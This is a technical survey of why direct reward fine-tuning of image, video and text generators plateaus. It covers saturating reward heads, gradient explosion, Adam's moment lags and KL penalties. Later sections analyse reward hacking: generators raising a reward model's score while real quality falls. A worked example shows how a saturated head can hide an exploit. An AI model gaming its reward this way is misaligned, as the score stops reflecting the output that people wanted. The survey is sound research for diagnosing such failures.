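These shortcuts discard the part of the gradient that captures how a change at one step affects later denoiser calls. Liang and colleagues call this part the nested gradient, and LeapAlign scales it down instead of removing it. According to Wang and colleagues, LeapAlign training can still become unstable when its two-step shortcut ends too far from the real image.

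In November 2026, Passaro and colleagues still gave unstable gradients as one reason to avoid full backpropagation.

### Rewards that the last steps cannot improve

Sending the gradient through only the last few steps avoids exploding gradients, but it can keep some rewards from improving. Wu and colleagues trained a generator to make symmetrical images. They scored each image by the absolute difference between it and its mirror image, divided by the spread of its pixel values, so lower scores were better. Five earlier methods and variants finished between 0.725 and 0.784, while DRTune reached 0.055. This reward has no squashing head to saturate, and an absolute difference has the same slope whether it is large or small.

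Symmetry depends on an image's layout, which the early denoising steps largely determine. ReFL and DRaFT-LV send no gradient to those steps. AlignProp does, training half the steps on average, so a missing gradient doesn't explain its failure. AlignProp is slow, and may have needed more than the two hours on four GPUs that every method had. In that time its aesthetic score reached only 6.6, while both ReFL variants were above 9.5.

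Even when only the last step carries the gradient, the earlier steps change too, because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues applied the LoRA weights from a DRaFT-K run during only part of sampling and found that the images changed substantially only if the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps. But no gradient had steered the earlier steps towards the reward.

A modest increase in K can therefore raise the level at which the reward plateaus. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video generator, the overall score rose from 53.16 with K = 1 to 55.38 with K = 4. Increasing K from three steps to four added only 0.33, close to the variation between repeated runs.

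The gradient can also vanish as it passes back through the denoising chain. *EasyTune* (2026) finds that in diffusion models that generate motion, the product of Jacobians decays rapidly towards zero at the early steps. A tiny gradient at the generator's weights therefore doesn't prove that the reward head is saturated.

### What Adam can and cannot cancel

This analysis is inferred from Adam's update rule. No published study has measured how Adam behaves with a saturating reward head.

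For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (2024) gives the equations. Without a correction that matters only early in training, they are:

```
m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g
v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²
update = η · m / (√v + ε)
```

Clark and colleagues used the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The small constant ε is usually 10⁻⁸.

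Suppose saturation multiplies every gradient by the same factor c from the first step on. Then m becomes c·m and v becomes c²·v:

```
update = η · c·m / (c·√v + ε) = η · m / (√v + ε/c)
```

Multiplying the gradients by c has the same effect on Adam's updates as dividing ε by c. With c = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam behaves as if the gradients were unchanged and ε were 10⁻⁶. The updates stay almost the same until ε/c approaches √v, where v is Adam's running average of the squared gradients before shrinkage.

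When gradients fall below Adam's ε, ε dominates the denominator and the updates shrink along with the gradient, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains. That paper also gives a version of Adam that uses an arctangent, needs no ε and is unaffected by the gradient's scale. For an adapter with 800,000 weights, a total gradient norm of 0.00001 corresponds to about 10⁻⁸ per weight, which is roughly the size of ε, so a logged norm near 0.00001 is a warning sign. At a norm of 0.001, the tightest cap that Clark and colleagues tried, a typical weight's gradient is still about 100 times larger than ε.

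The choice of Adam's ε seems to matter little in ordinary training. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found similar language-model results for values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. This may not hold for a saturated reward, whose gradients could be much smaller. If rounding has made the head's slope exactly zero, changing ε can't restore the gradient.

Adam cannot correct the 38-to-1 imbalance in weight between images at logits 0 and 5, because training combines the images' gradients before Adam receives them. If the reward is a probability, the low weight does little harm at logit 5, where an image can gain less than 0.007. But an image at logit −5 gets the same low weight and could gain more than 0.99. If half a batch is at 0 and half at −5, the half at −5 supplies less than 3% of the gradient. The average reward could then level off once the model has solved the easier prompts, with the harder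 ones barely improved.

Adam adjusts slowly to a sudden drop in gradient size because m averages over about 10 steps and v over about 1,000, so the drop reaches the numerator of the update long before the denominator. *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) traces this lag to the difference between β1 and β2. After a 38-fold drop, the updates would soon fall to about 2.6% of their former size, then recover to only 4.3% after 1,000 steps and 7% after 2,000. A drop halfway through a 2,000-step run would therefore look like a permanent stall.

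A sigmoid usually saturates more gradually, but its gradient can still shrink too fast for Adam to compensate. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) shows that when the gradient shrinks fast enough, v stops tracking the squared gradient and decays by the factor β₂ at each step. At β₂ = 0.999, √v then takes about 2,000 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7. Well past its centre, the sigmoid's slope falls by the same factor for each unit that the logit rises, so Adam can compensate fully only if the logit rises by no more than about one unit per 2,000 steps. A logit that starts out rising faster slows to roughly that rate and takes around 10,000 steps to go from 5 to 10. This assumes that all the images saturate together and that the feature and sampler sensitivities stay constant.

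The slow average of squared gradients, v, also prolongs the effect of an exploding gradient. Kim (2026) shows in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* that old squared gradients alone can slow progress. A single gradient 100 times the usual size multiplies v by 11, which cuts later updates to about 30% of their normal size once the spike has faded from m. The spike's contribution to v takes about 2,300 steps to shrink to v's usual value. This could be another reason tight clipping helped when K was 50.

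The lag can also cause trouble when gradients grow again. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) points out that a long period of tiny gradients makes v so small that a few noisier gradients can produce huge random steps. A stalled run may therefore end in a sudden jump, which isn't necessarily an improvement. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), divides by the largest v so far. This prevents such jumps but also keeps updates small after a lasting drop in gradient size.

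### Schedules and penalties

A falling learning rate flattens the reward curve even if the gradient stays strong. In their 10,000-step runs, Clark and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 10/√step after the first 100 steps. The rate fell to 32% of its original value at step 1,000 and 10% at step 10,000, so the whole run could move the weights about as much as 1,900 steps at the full rate. They report that this decay slightly improved results but was not critical.

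Weight decay pulls every trained weight towards zero. With LoRA, zero weights restore the original generator, so this pull works against the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that its strength depends on a fixed coefficient and the learning rate, not on recent gradients, so it continues after the reward gradient has vanished. It was too weak to halt Clark and colleagues' long runs. With their coefficient of 0.1 and learning rate of 0.0002, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by about 18% over 10,000 steps.

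A KL penalty, which discourages drift from the pretrained model, is more likely to stop the reward from rising. Clark and colleagues implemented it as the squared difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' noise predictions at the last denoising step. In *Reward Score Matching*'s version of the DRaFT update, the difference from the pretrained model counteracts the reward gradient, and training stops when the two balance.

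In the simplest case, suppose the reward rises by k for each unit of distance d from the original model, and the penalty is βd². The balance point is then:

```
d = k / (2β)
```

At that point the total gradient is zero, but the reward gradient is still at full strength. If the head then starts to saturate, k falls and the balance point moves back towards the original model. A plateau can therefore have both causes at once. Adam doesn't help, because it rescales the total gradient without changing the ratio between reward and penalty.

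A cap in the training loss also produces a plateau, but a deliberate one, close to a score that the designer chose.

### A real maximum, or an adapter at its limit

The generator may have reached a local maximum, where no small change to its weights raises the average reward. Individual images can still have strong gradients there, but the changes that would improve one image make others worse, so the gradients cancel when averaged. In a saturated run, by contrast, each image's gradient is small.

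The reward may also have a ceiling. The symmetry measure, for example, cannot go below zero. But the rating scale used to train a reward model doesn't reliably indicate its ceiling. Wu and colleagues' DRTune run reached an average aesthetic score of 10.36, although the predictor was trained on ratings that stop at 10.

The adapter's low rank also limits what the generator can learn. Clark and colleagues used ranks of 8 and 32, and Wu and colleagues used 128. No study has isolated adapter rank as the cause of a plateau in direct reward fine-tuning.

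Comparing runs can rule out both of these limits. Clark and colleagues used the same adapter settings for all their large HPSv2 runs, and DRaFT-LV reached 0.3536, so neither the adapter nor a ceiling in the reward can explain why DRaFT-50 ended at 0.3033. The same reasoning applies to the symmetry reward, where DRTune succeeded and other methods failed with LoRA weights of the same rank. These comparisons don't rule out that the weaker runs were stuck at a poor local maximum.

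### Signs in the training logs

The reward curve and the total gradient norm are not enough to distinguish these causes. A more useful log would also include the head's input for each image, the gradient norm before clipping, the separate reward and penalty gradients, and the size of each update relative to the learning rate. The signs below follow from the mechanisms above, but no study has tested them as a diagnostic.

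| Cause | Gradient | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated head | Small for most individual images | Head inputs lie in the flat region; the logit may still creep upwards |
| Exploding chain | Large and irregular before clipping, and larger for higher K | Clipping is active on most steps; progress is poor from the start |
| Vanishing chain | Normal at the finished image, tiny at the early steps | Head inputs lie outside the flat region |
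| Gradient reaches only the last steps | Normal | Textures change but the layout does not |
| Adam's slow average | Recently much smaller, or normal again after a spike | √v is far above the current gradient; updates are small for the learning rate |
| Learning-rate decay | Normal | Updates shrink in step with the schedule |
| KL penalty | Reward gradient is normal, total is near zero | Distance from the original model stops growing |
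| Capped loss | Exactly zero for images above the cap | Average reward settles near the cap |
| Local maximum or adapter limit | Normal for individual images, near zero on average | Head inputs lie outside the flat region; a longer run at the same settings brings no gain |

A small gradient at the weights could come from a small head slope, low feature sensitivity or low sampler sensitivity. If the head slope, calculated from the logged head inputs, is normal but the gradient at the finished image is tiny, the feature network is the likely cause. If the gradient is normal at the image but tiny at the weights, it is shrinking in the decoder or the sampling chain, and changing the reward head would not restore it.

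## What happens when the saturation is removed?

Two papers from 2026 compare training a generator on a sigmoid's output with training it on the logit fed into that sigmoid, and in both the logit worked better. Neither experiment is direct reward fine-tuning of an image generator. One trains a video generator but uses only the reward's value, and the other backpropagates through a sampler but generates text.

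### Logits against probabilities in a video generator

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes image-to-video generators to improve the motion in their videos. Its reward models are discriminators that learn to tell real videos from generated ones, using pixel movement between frames and the paths of tracked points. Each discriminator outputs a logit for the video being real.

The discriminator's gradient never reaches the generator. Training instead gives each generated video b an advantage, A_b, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average of its batch, and uses this as a weight:

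```
A_b   =  ( r_b − average r ) / β
loss  =  A_b × (denoising error on generated video b)
         +  (denoising error on a real video)
```

Minimising this loss makes videos with positive advantages more likely and videos with negative advantages less likely. The second term keeps the generator close to real footage.

Ye and colleagues report that when they used the probability as the reward, the advantages shrank almost to zero and training of the LoRA weights effectively stalled. Using the raw logit instead kept the advantages well separated, and training worked. They clipped the advantages because logits are unbounded, using a range of −10 to 10 in their published settings.

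Another run in the paper gives an idea of how strong this compression can be. Its average reward on validation videos started at −5.15. The run combined two discriminators, but if we treat that average as a single logit, two typical videos might have logits of −5.65 and −4.65. These logits differ by 1, but the corresponding probabilities differ by only 0.006, about 170 times less. Using the probability as the reward would then weaken it as much as raising β from its default of 100 to about 17,000. In a separate test with raw logits, raising β from 1 to 100 cut the gain in reward over nine epochs from 2.7 to 0.5.

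For small differences between videos, the sigmoid shrinks the advantages by p(1 − p), the same factor by which it would shrink a pixel gradient. But the shrinkage occurs at a different point and has different remedies. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as many policy gradient methods do, would have restored their size. Ye and colleagues deliberately omitted that step because it distorts the weighting when all the rewards in a group are similar. Adam could not compensate for the shrinkage either, because the anchor term kept its full strength.

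When the advantage is clipped at 10, a video above that limit still contributes to the update with a weight of 10. If a direct method clipped the logit, every image beyond the limit would have zero gradient, as with the capped losses described earlier.

The evidence is thin because the comparison takes up one paragraph of the paper, with no scores or training curves. Ye and colleagues don't mention trying a smaller β with the sigmoid, so the comparison can't separate the effect of saturation from that of a reward term that was too weak. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so it weakens the reward gradient even where it isn't saturated.

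It is also unclear what happened to the stalled generator. When the advantages are zero, the loss reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which lowered a measure of motion from 4.39 to 2.69 in the paper's main comparison. A generator with a saturated reward might therefore have lost motion instead of staying unchanged.

### Logits against probabilities in a flow language model

Han and colleagues' experiment is closer to direct reward fine-tuning because the reward gradient passes through the sampler. Their language model has 105 million parameters and turns noise into text over 64 denoising steps. For each update, they run the sampler without gradients to a random step between 8 and 40, then send the critic's gradient back through a single denoiser call, much as ReFL does with images.

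They tested the head on one task, Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. They kept the starting model, the critic, the range of steps and the training budget fixed, and changed only whether the generator maximised the critic's predicted probability of success or its logit:

| What the generator maximised | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 44.0% | 44.0% |
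| Probability | 54.2% | 51.4% |
| Logit | 58.2% | 57.5% |

Training on the probability instead of the logit produced a gain that was 4.0 points smaller at the best checkpoint and 6.1 points smaller at the last. These gains were still 72% and 55% of the logit's, so training stalled only partially. Han and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the probability's gradient, which fades on examples whose outcome is nearly decided, so the model stops learning from them and levels off earlier.

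That explanation is incomplete. A vanishing gradient alone would leave accuracy flat, but with the probability as the reward, accuracy fell 2.8 points after its peak. Adam may be part of the reason, because it can keep updating the weights even when the gradient contains little useful information.

The difference in final accuracy is more convincing than the difference in best accuracy. The test set has about 800 puzzles, which gives each accuracy a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, and many of the puzzles are reorderings of the same four numbers. Comparing both versions on the same puzzles reduces the uncertainty, but the paper gives no error bars for this comparison and does not repeat it on its other three tasks. The choice of sampler also mattered more than the choice of head. Training with a 16-step sampler, which needs less compute, and testing with the 64-step one lowered accuracy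 by 9.4 points.

### A case where removing the sigmoid hurt

A squashing function can also be useful. *Think Right* (2025) trains a language model to reason at a suitable length, using a policy gradient and a length bonus that contains a sigmoid. Replacing this bonus with a linear one lowered accuracy below the original model's on all three test sets. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.1%.

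Excessive shortening doesn't explain the loss on AMC, because a version with a flatter sigmoid scored 71.3% with answers about as long as the linear version's, around 4,000 tokens. The paper attributes the difference to the sigmoid's smoothing, which made training more stable.

This sigmoid shaped a bonus for length, whereas the reward heads in the other two experiments used sigmoids to convert a learned score into a probability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a linear reward is always better.

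### Why similar rewards stall a policy gradient

The stall that Ye and colleagues saw is closely related to a theorem about language models. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected policy gradient for a prompt vanishes when the model's answers to it all earn nearly the same reward. This holds even if that reward is far below the best possible:

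```
‖gradient of V(x)‖  ≤  6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)
```

V(x) is the average reward for prompt x, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. L is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ measures how strongly the model's weights affect its token logits. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

The proof rests on the fact that a constant reward produces no policy gradient on average. It picks a cutoff c and splits the answers by how far their reward is from the average:

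1. Answers within c of the average contribute at most 2Lγc, because their rewards are almost constant.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other answers have a total probability of at most s²/c². Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so these answers contribute at most 4Lγs²/c².
3. Setting c to s^(2/3) makes both limits proportional to s^(2/3), and they add up to the bound.

The Chebyshev step carries over to any bounded image reward, whether a probability or a cosine, but the limit on each answer's contribution does not. That limit relies on the softmax over tokens, which keeps the gradient of each token's log-probability below 2γ. Image samplers trained with a policy gradient add Gaussian noise at each step, and the gradient of that step's log-probability grows without limit as the noise shrinks. This problem arose in practice in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow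 Matching* (2025), which trains image generators with a policy gradient. The paper removes the noise variance from a denominator because dividing by values near zero in the last steps made training unstable.

A similar bound still holds for images. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

```
‖gradient of V(x)‖  ≤  s · √( E ‖gradient of log p‖² )
```

Here p is the probability density of the sampler's random steps. If the second factor is finite, a small enough spread in the rewards makes the policy gradient small for images too. But the bound becomes useless as the sampler's noise approaches zero.

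For direct reward fine-tuning with a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the spread of the rewards is a poor guide to the gradient. If a generator always produced the same picture for a prompt, the spread would be zero, yet the reward model could still supply a strong gradient for improving that picture. A yes-or-no test that half of the pictures pass gives the largest possible spread but no useful gradient. A saturated sigmoid shrinks both the spread and the pixel gradient, which makes it easy to confuse a low spread with a vanishing gradient.

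Razin and colleagues also checked that the obstacle was the small gradient rather than a failure to sample good answers. They built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. For some inputs, earlier training had made the correct answer very unlikely, so nearly all of the model's answers earned the same low reward. Training on the reward could not reach a high score on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct answers quickly did.

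Neither Adam nor higher learning rates solved the problem. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, rates 10 to 1,000 times the default lowered the training reward from 0.10 to 0.05 or less. Supervised training beforehand raised it to 0.54. The experiments used small and medium-sized language models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a language model that has almost mastered its training problems. The paper selected 2,147 mathematics problems that the model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)), which approaches zero as the success rate p approaches 1. This resembles the sigmoid's slope only in form, since p here is a success rate across attempts and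 not the output of a reward head. Standard training on these problems raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 40.7%.

Kim and colleagues then took a failed attempt at each problem, cut it off partway, and trained the model to continue from there. They chose the cut so the model would succeed about half the time, which makes the spread of the rewards as large as possible. The average score rose to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% from training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems. The original problems could therefore still teach the model something after the usual training on them had stalled, without any change to the reward.

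### The missing image experiment

No published study appears to have changed only the head of an image preference or aesthetic model and compared the results under direct reward fine-tuning. This is the main gap in the evidence, and the two existing comparisons do not fill it. In the video experiment, no reward gradient reaches the generator. The text experiment uses a critic that keeps learning, whereas an image reward model usually stays frozen.

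*Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) comes close to testing this. One of its experiments fine-tunes a CIFAR-10 image generator to increase a classifier's probability for the class "Dog". Its two ablations vary the reward strength and the reference distribution used in training, but neither replaces the probability with a logit. The probability reward rose steadily when the reference distribution was updated during training, so a bounded reward did not prevent progress there.

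A one-step generator would suit a head swap well because it has no long sampling chain in which gradients could explode. But this method also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as how poorly an image compresses as a JPEG. The swap might therefore affect training through the reward's values, as in the video experiment, and we might learn little about pixel gradients from it.

The best-known image reward models saturate little, so an experiment with them would have to add a steep sigmoid and check whether a run that normally improves now stalls. A more natural experiment would compare two rewards from a vision-language model, the probability of "yes" and its log-odds.

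The outcome is hard to predict because it depends on how much of the gradient shrinkage Adam cancels. Each version would also need its own learning-rate search, which neither of the 2026 comparisons reports.

### Higher reward without better output

If swapping the head restarts training, the head contributed to the stall, but the extra reward may not reflect better output. In the Game24 comparison the gain was real, because a program checked the answers to puzzles that the model had not trained on. But Han and colleagues refitted the critic's head after every update, using fresh answers from the current model.

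When Han and colleagues kept the critic frozen and used its logit as the objective, the logit on the training batch rose from about 3 to more than 80, while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to zero. A sigmoid's slope at a logit of 80 is about 10⁻³⁵, so a generator maximising the probability would have lost its gradient long before the logit got that high. They did not test a frozen critic with the probability as the objective.

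The video experiments had similar results. With fixed discriminators, the average reward rose from −5.15 to −2.22, but by the ninth epoch the overall score on VBench, a separate video benchmark, had fallen from its peak of 84.76 to 81.90. When Ye and colleagues kept training the discriminators on newly generated videos, the VBench score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

Image rewards that never saturated have the same weakness. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* reports that when FLUX.1-dev was optimised for PickScore and HPSv2, higher scores did not necessarily mean better pictures, and the images often contained too much detail.

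## Does reward hacking stop when the score stops rising?

Reward hacking usually starts while the score is still rising, so a plateau comes too late to prevent it and doesn't undo the exploits the generator has already learned. With a saturated head, hacking can even continue while barely showing in the reward curve. A flat region in the reward head can still limit hacking, mainly when the training loss also penalises drift from the pretrained model.

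### Quality falls while the score rises

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tracked the trained score and three others over the same run. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo to maximise only the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Of the other reward models, ICT also measures text alignment, while HPS and HP predict human preferences. The changes from the original generator were:

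| Training step | CLIP (trained) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Both preference scores clearly fell between steps 200 and 300, while CLIP was still rising fast. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP gained only 0.7 percentage points. The decline in HPS also slowed almost to a stop, but HP lost another 3.4 points, more than in all the earlier steps combined.

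Saturation probably didn't cause the slowdown. The CLIP score rose from 0.29 to 0.31. If the score is a plain cosine, as its size suggests, the slope of the cosine fell only from 0.957 to 0.950 over that range.

Part of the decline could be a real trade-off, because a picture can match its prompt better and still please people less. Human ratings are stronger evidence. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports them for FLUX.1-dev after training on HPSv2.1, with five annotators judging the images for each of 500 prompts. ReFL raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.289 to 0.298, but the share of images rated excellent fell from 5.3% to 3.1% overall and from 8.2% to 5.5% for realism.

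The ReFL images had higher average scores than the originals on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, so these three held-out reward models didn't detect a decline that people noticed. The scores come from the end of training, so they don't show when the decline began. But the slope of the cosine at 0.298 is still 0.95, so the quality loss didn't require a saturated head. DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method, also lowered the overall rating, to 3.7%, so the loss didn't require the reward model's gradient either.

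Clark and colleagues described a similar order of events in 2023. With the LAION aesthetic reward, the images improved before their diversity collapsed. Adding a term that rewarded differences between images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score. With a CLIP reward, the score improved, but image quality degraded after many training steps.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee et al., 2025) reports the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using three random seeds. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but three measures of prompt alignment and two of diversity dropped sharply.

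When Prabhudesai and colleagues used full backpropagation, their generator collapsed to a single image. This case is harder to classify, because a collapse is reward hacking only if the score rose. They attribute it to over-optimising the reward, but exploding gradients could also ruin a generator without raising its score much.

### When the decline begins in video training

The start of the decline depends heavily on the reward. *Diffusion-DRF* fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B with several rewards and measured the results on VBench-2.0, a benchmark that combines 18 separate scores. The paper reports the best checkpoint for each reward:

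| Training reward | Best overall score | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 52.99 | |
| PickScore | 49.62 | Drops far below the original early on |
| VideoAlign, a video preference model | 53.55 | Peaks at step 500, then declines gradually |
| Diffusion-DRF with long explanations | 54.85 | Peaks at about step 2,000; 51.89 at step 3,000 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | Best at step 1,500; collapses after about step 3,000 |

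Even the best PickScore checkpoint was 3.4 points worse than the original generator. Its diversity score was 29.5, compared with 58.6 for the original and 52.4 for VideoAlign. Training with VideoAlign gave a small improvement at first, so stopping at the right time would have helped with that reward.

These curves plot the benchmark score, not the training reward, so they can't show whether each decline began before or after a plateau in the reward. They do show that a reward with a flat region doesn't guarantee stability. Diffusion-DRF maximises the log-probability of a vision-language model's reference answers to questions about the video. This reward flattens as those answers become near-certain, but training still collapsed. The benchmark scores don't show how close to certain the answers were by then.

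The longer explanations, often more than 100 words, helped at first but led to an earlier collapse. The paper suggests that their many irrelevant words diluted the useful gradient. If so, the content of the reward affected when training collapsed, even though both versions used the same kind of head.

### Steep rewards

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a small change to an image causes a large change in a classifier's output. They measure how sharply the reward falls near a generated image x:

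```
S = average of [ r(x) − (lowest r(x + ε) with ‖ε‖ < ρ) ]
```

For a small radius ρ, the steepest way down is directly against the gradient, and moving a distance ρ in that direction lowers the reward by about ρ times the gradient's length. Therefore:

```
S ≈ ρ × average ‖gradient of r with respect to x‖
```

Kim and Sim tracked S while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2. S had a correlation of −0.802 with the held-out PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward gradient at the image was steeper. If flat regions were the main cause of hacking, the correlations should have been positive.

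A correlation within one training run is weak evidence of cause, because sharpness and held-out scores could both simply drift with time. Kim and Sim therefore also changed the training. Their method, RSA-FT, maximises the lowest reward near the image instead of the reward at the image itself. To first order, this subtracts the sharpness from the reward:

```
flattened reward ≈ r(x) − ρ × ‖gradient of r with respect to x‖
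```

RSA-FT shifts the image a distance of 0.01 against the reward gradient, then uses the gradient at the shifted image. It also shifts the generator's weights in the same way before computing the update. The reward model does not need retraining.

On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp alone raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. Adding RSA-FT brought the scores to 32.02 and 21.53. ReFL alone reached 34.95 and 21.96, and adding RSA-FT raised these to 35.81 and 22.13. AlignProp alone scored so far below ReFL that much of its gain from RSA-FT may have come from better optimisation rather than less reward hacking.

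In a study, 17 annotators preferred the look of the RSA-FT images in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the generator and training method. Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for firm conclusions.

RSA-FT "flattens" the reward by steering training away from places where a tiny change to the image would lose much of the reward. Unlike a saturated reward, the flattened reward keeps its gradient, which is consistent with the trained score rising along with the held-out scores.

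### Late denoising steps

Hacking also depends on which denoising steps receive the gradient. To test this, Shen, Li and colleagues used Direct-Align, their method for training any step with a single denoiser call. It adds known noise ε to a finished image, lets the denoiser remove a small share Δσ of it, and removes the rest exactly:

```
x_t    =  α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε
guess  =  ( x_t − Δσ · ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − (σ_t − Δσ) · ε ) / α_t
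```

The estimate stays accurate even when x_t is almost pure noise, because most of the noise is known. The reward gradient passes through only one denoiser call, so it doesn't explode as it can over a chain of calls.

Shen and colleagues used PickScore as the reward to train one version of FLUX on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one on the least noisy quarter and one on all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared an image from each version and marked the worst one as hacked if it looked, for example, too smooth or too saturated. Training only on the late, least noisy steps led to a much higher hacking rate than training only on the early, noisiest ones. Training on all steps also led to considerable hacking, which they attribute to the late steps.

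Late steps mostly set fine detail, and Shen, Li and colleagues think the late-step version overfitted to PickScore's preference for smooth images. ReFL and DRaFT-LV may therefore be especially prone to hacking, since both send the gradient only to late steps. All three versions used the same reward head, so a difference in heads can't explain the result.

In this test, annotators could mark only the worst of the three images, so a low rate for early-step training means only that it led to less reward hacking than the other versions. And if early-step training raised PickScore more slowly, part of its advantage may have come from weaker optimisation.

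### How a flat score can hide an exploit

A saturated score and a hacked image can easily coincide. Suppose that a sigmoid head receives a logit with two parts: q, which reflects real quality, and e, which comes from exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Both parts have the same slope:

```
p = σ(q + e)        ∂p/∂q = ∂p/∂e = p(1 − p)
```

The head gives quality (q) and the exploit (e) equal weight, so how much each one rises depends on how easily the generator can change it. Suppose e rises four times as fast as q. When the logit has climbed from 0 to 5, q is 1 and e is 4. The score is 0.9933, the same as for an image with q = 5 and e = 0.

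The exploit has already brought the score close to its maximum, so raising q from 1 to 5 would add only 0.0066, even though the picture would be much better. Training therefore has almost no gradient toward a better picture, and none toward removing the exploit, because lowering e would lower the score.

Hacking can continue from there. If Adam keeps the updates large enough, the logit can climb from 5 to 10, with q rising to 2 and e to 8. The exploit doubles while the score rises by less than 0.007, which would look like a plateau on most plots.

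This example is a calculation, and most of the image experiments above can't test it because their reward heads barely saturate. Han and colleagues' run with a frozen critic shows how large the effect could be. The logit rose from about 3 to more than 80 while the correct answers disappeared. Plotted as a probability, that rise would go from 0.95 to 1.00 and look almost flat.

Saturation would also weaken a defence based on sharpness. Kim and Sim's measure is proportional to the gradient at the image, which includes the slope of the reward head. The same exploit would therefore appear 38 times less sharp at logit 5 than at logit 0, even if the same pixel change moved the logit equally far. HPSv2, the reward in their experiments, has a cosine head and avoids this problem in its usual score range.

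### The case for saturation as a brake

Some flattening can still be useful. Once an image scores near the top, a bounded reward can barely increase, so its gradient does little to push the generator toward the extreme images that would raise a logit to 80. In a batch with mixed scores, a sigmoid also shifts training away from images that already score highly.

The brake is much stronger when the loss also penalises drift. Suppose the logit starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each unit of distance d from the pretrained model, and the penalty is 0.01·d². Multiplying the sigmoid by 4 gives both rewards the same slope at the start:

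```
raw logit:   d − 0.01·d²          highest at d = 50
sigmoid:     4σ(d) − 0.01·d²      highest at d ≈ 3.9
```

With the raw logit, the generator drifts almost 13 times as far as with the sigmoid before the penalty balances the reward. If the worst exploits lie far from the pretrained model, the sigmoid keeps the generator away from them. Without the penalty, the sigmoid slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

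A cap in the training loss and early stopping both avoid the long stretch of training in which a small gain in score may come with a large loss of quality. In the video experiments, stopping at step 500 kept VideoAlign's small improvement and avoided the later decline.

### Tests of brakes on the reward

Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and LoRA scaling as ways to limit over-optimisation. They trained with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out evaluator. LoRA scaling worked best. It multiplies the trained LoRA weights by a constant below 1 after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original.

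The three brakes give different PickScore results at the same HPSv2 score. This suggests that image quality depends on both the trained score, which is all that a cap controls, and how the generator reached that score.

In the other direction, training on PickScore with DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875, about 23% of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. With DRaFT-LV the figure was about 21%. Some of the shortfall arises because the two reward models learned from different human choices, so it isn't all hacking. But it shows how little of a rise in one preference score may carry over to another.

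Ba and colleagues tested something closer to a cap. They argue that prompts differ in the highest reward a good image can reach, so using the same target for every prompt encourages reward hacking. This argument applies to a real cap, whose level determines when the gradient vanishes. But in the loss they attribute to earlier methods, the target is a constant that has no effect on the gradient.

Their "separate-constraints" baseline gives each prompt its own target for each of four reward models, estimated from 50 generated images:

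```
loss = Σ_k (target_k − r_k)²        slope with respect to r_k:  −2 · (target_k − r_k)
```

When the loss sets a target for each reward, its gradient fades as the reward approaches the target and changes sign above it. With this loss, 6.68% of images scored worse than the original generator's on all four reward models. The fading gradient made results worse by this measure, since ordinary weighted sums of the rewards, without targets, gave between 2.57% and 3.74%.

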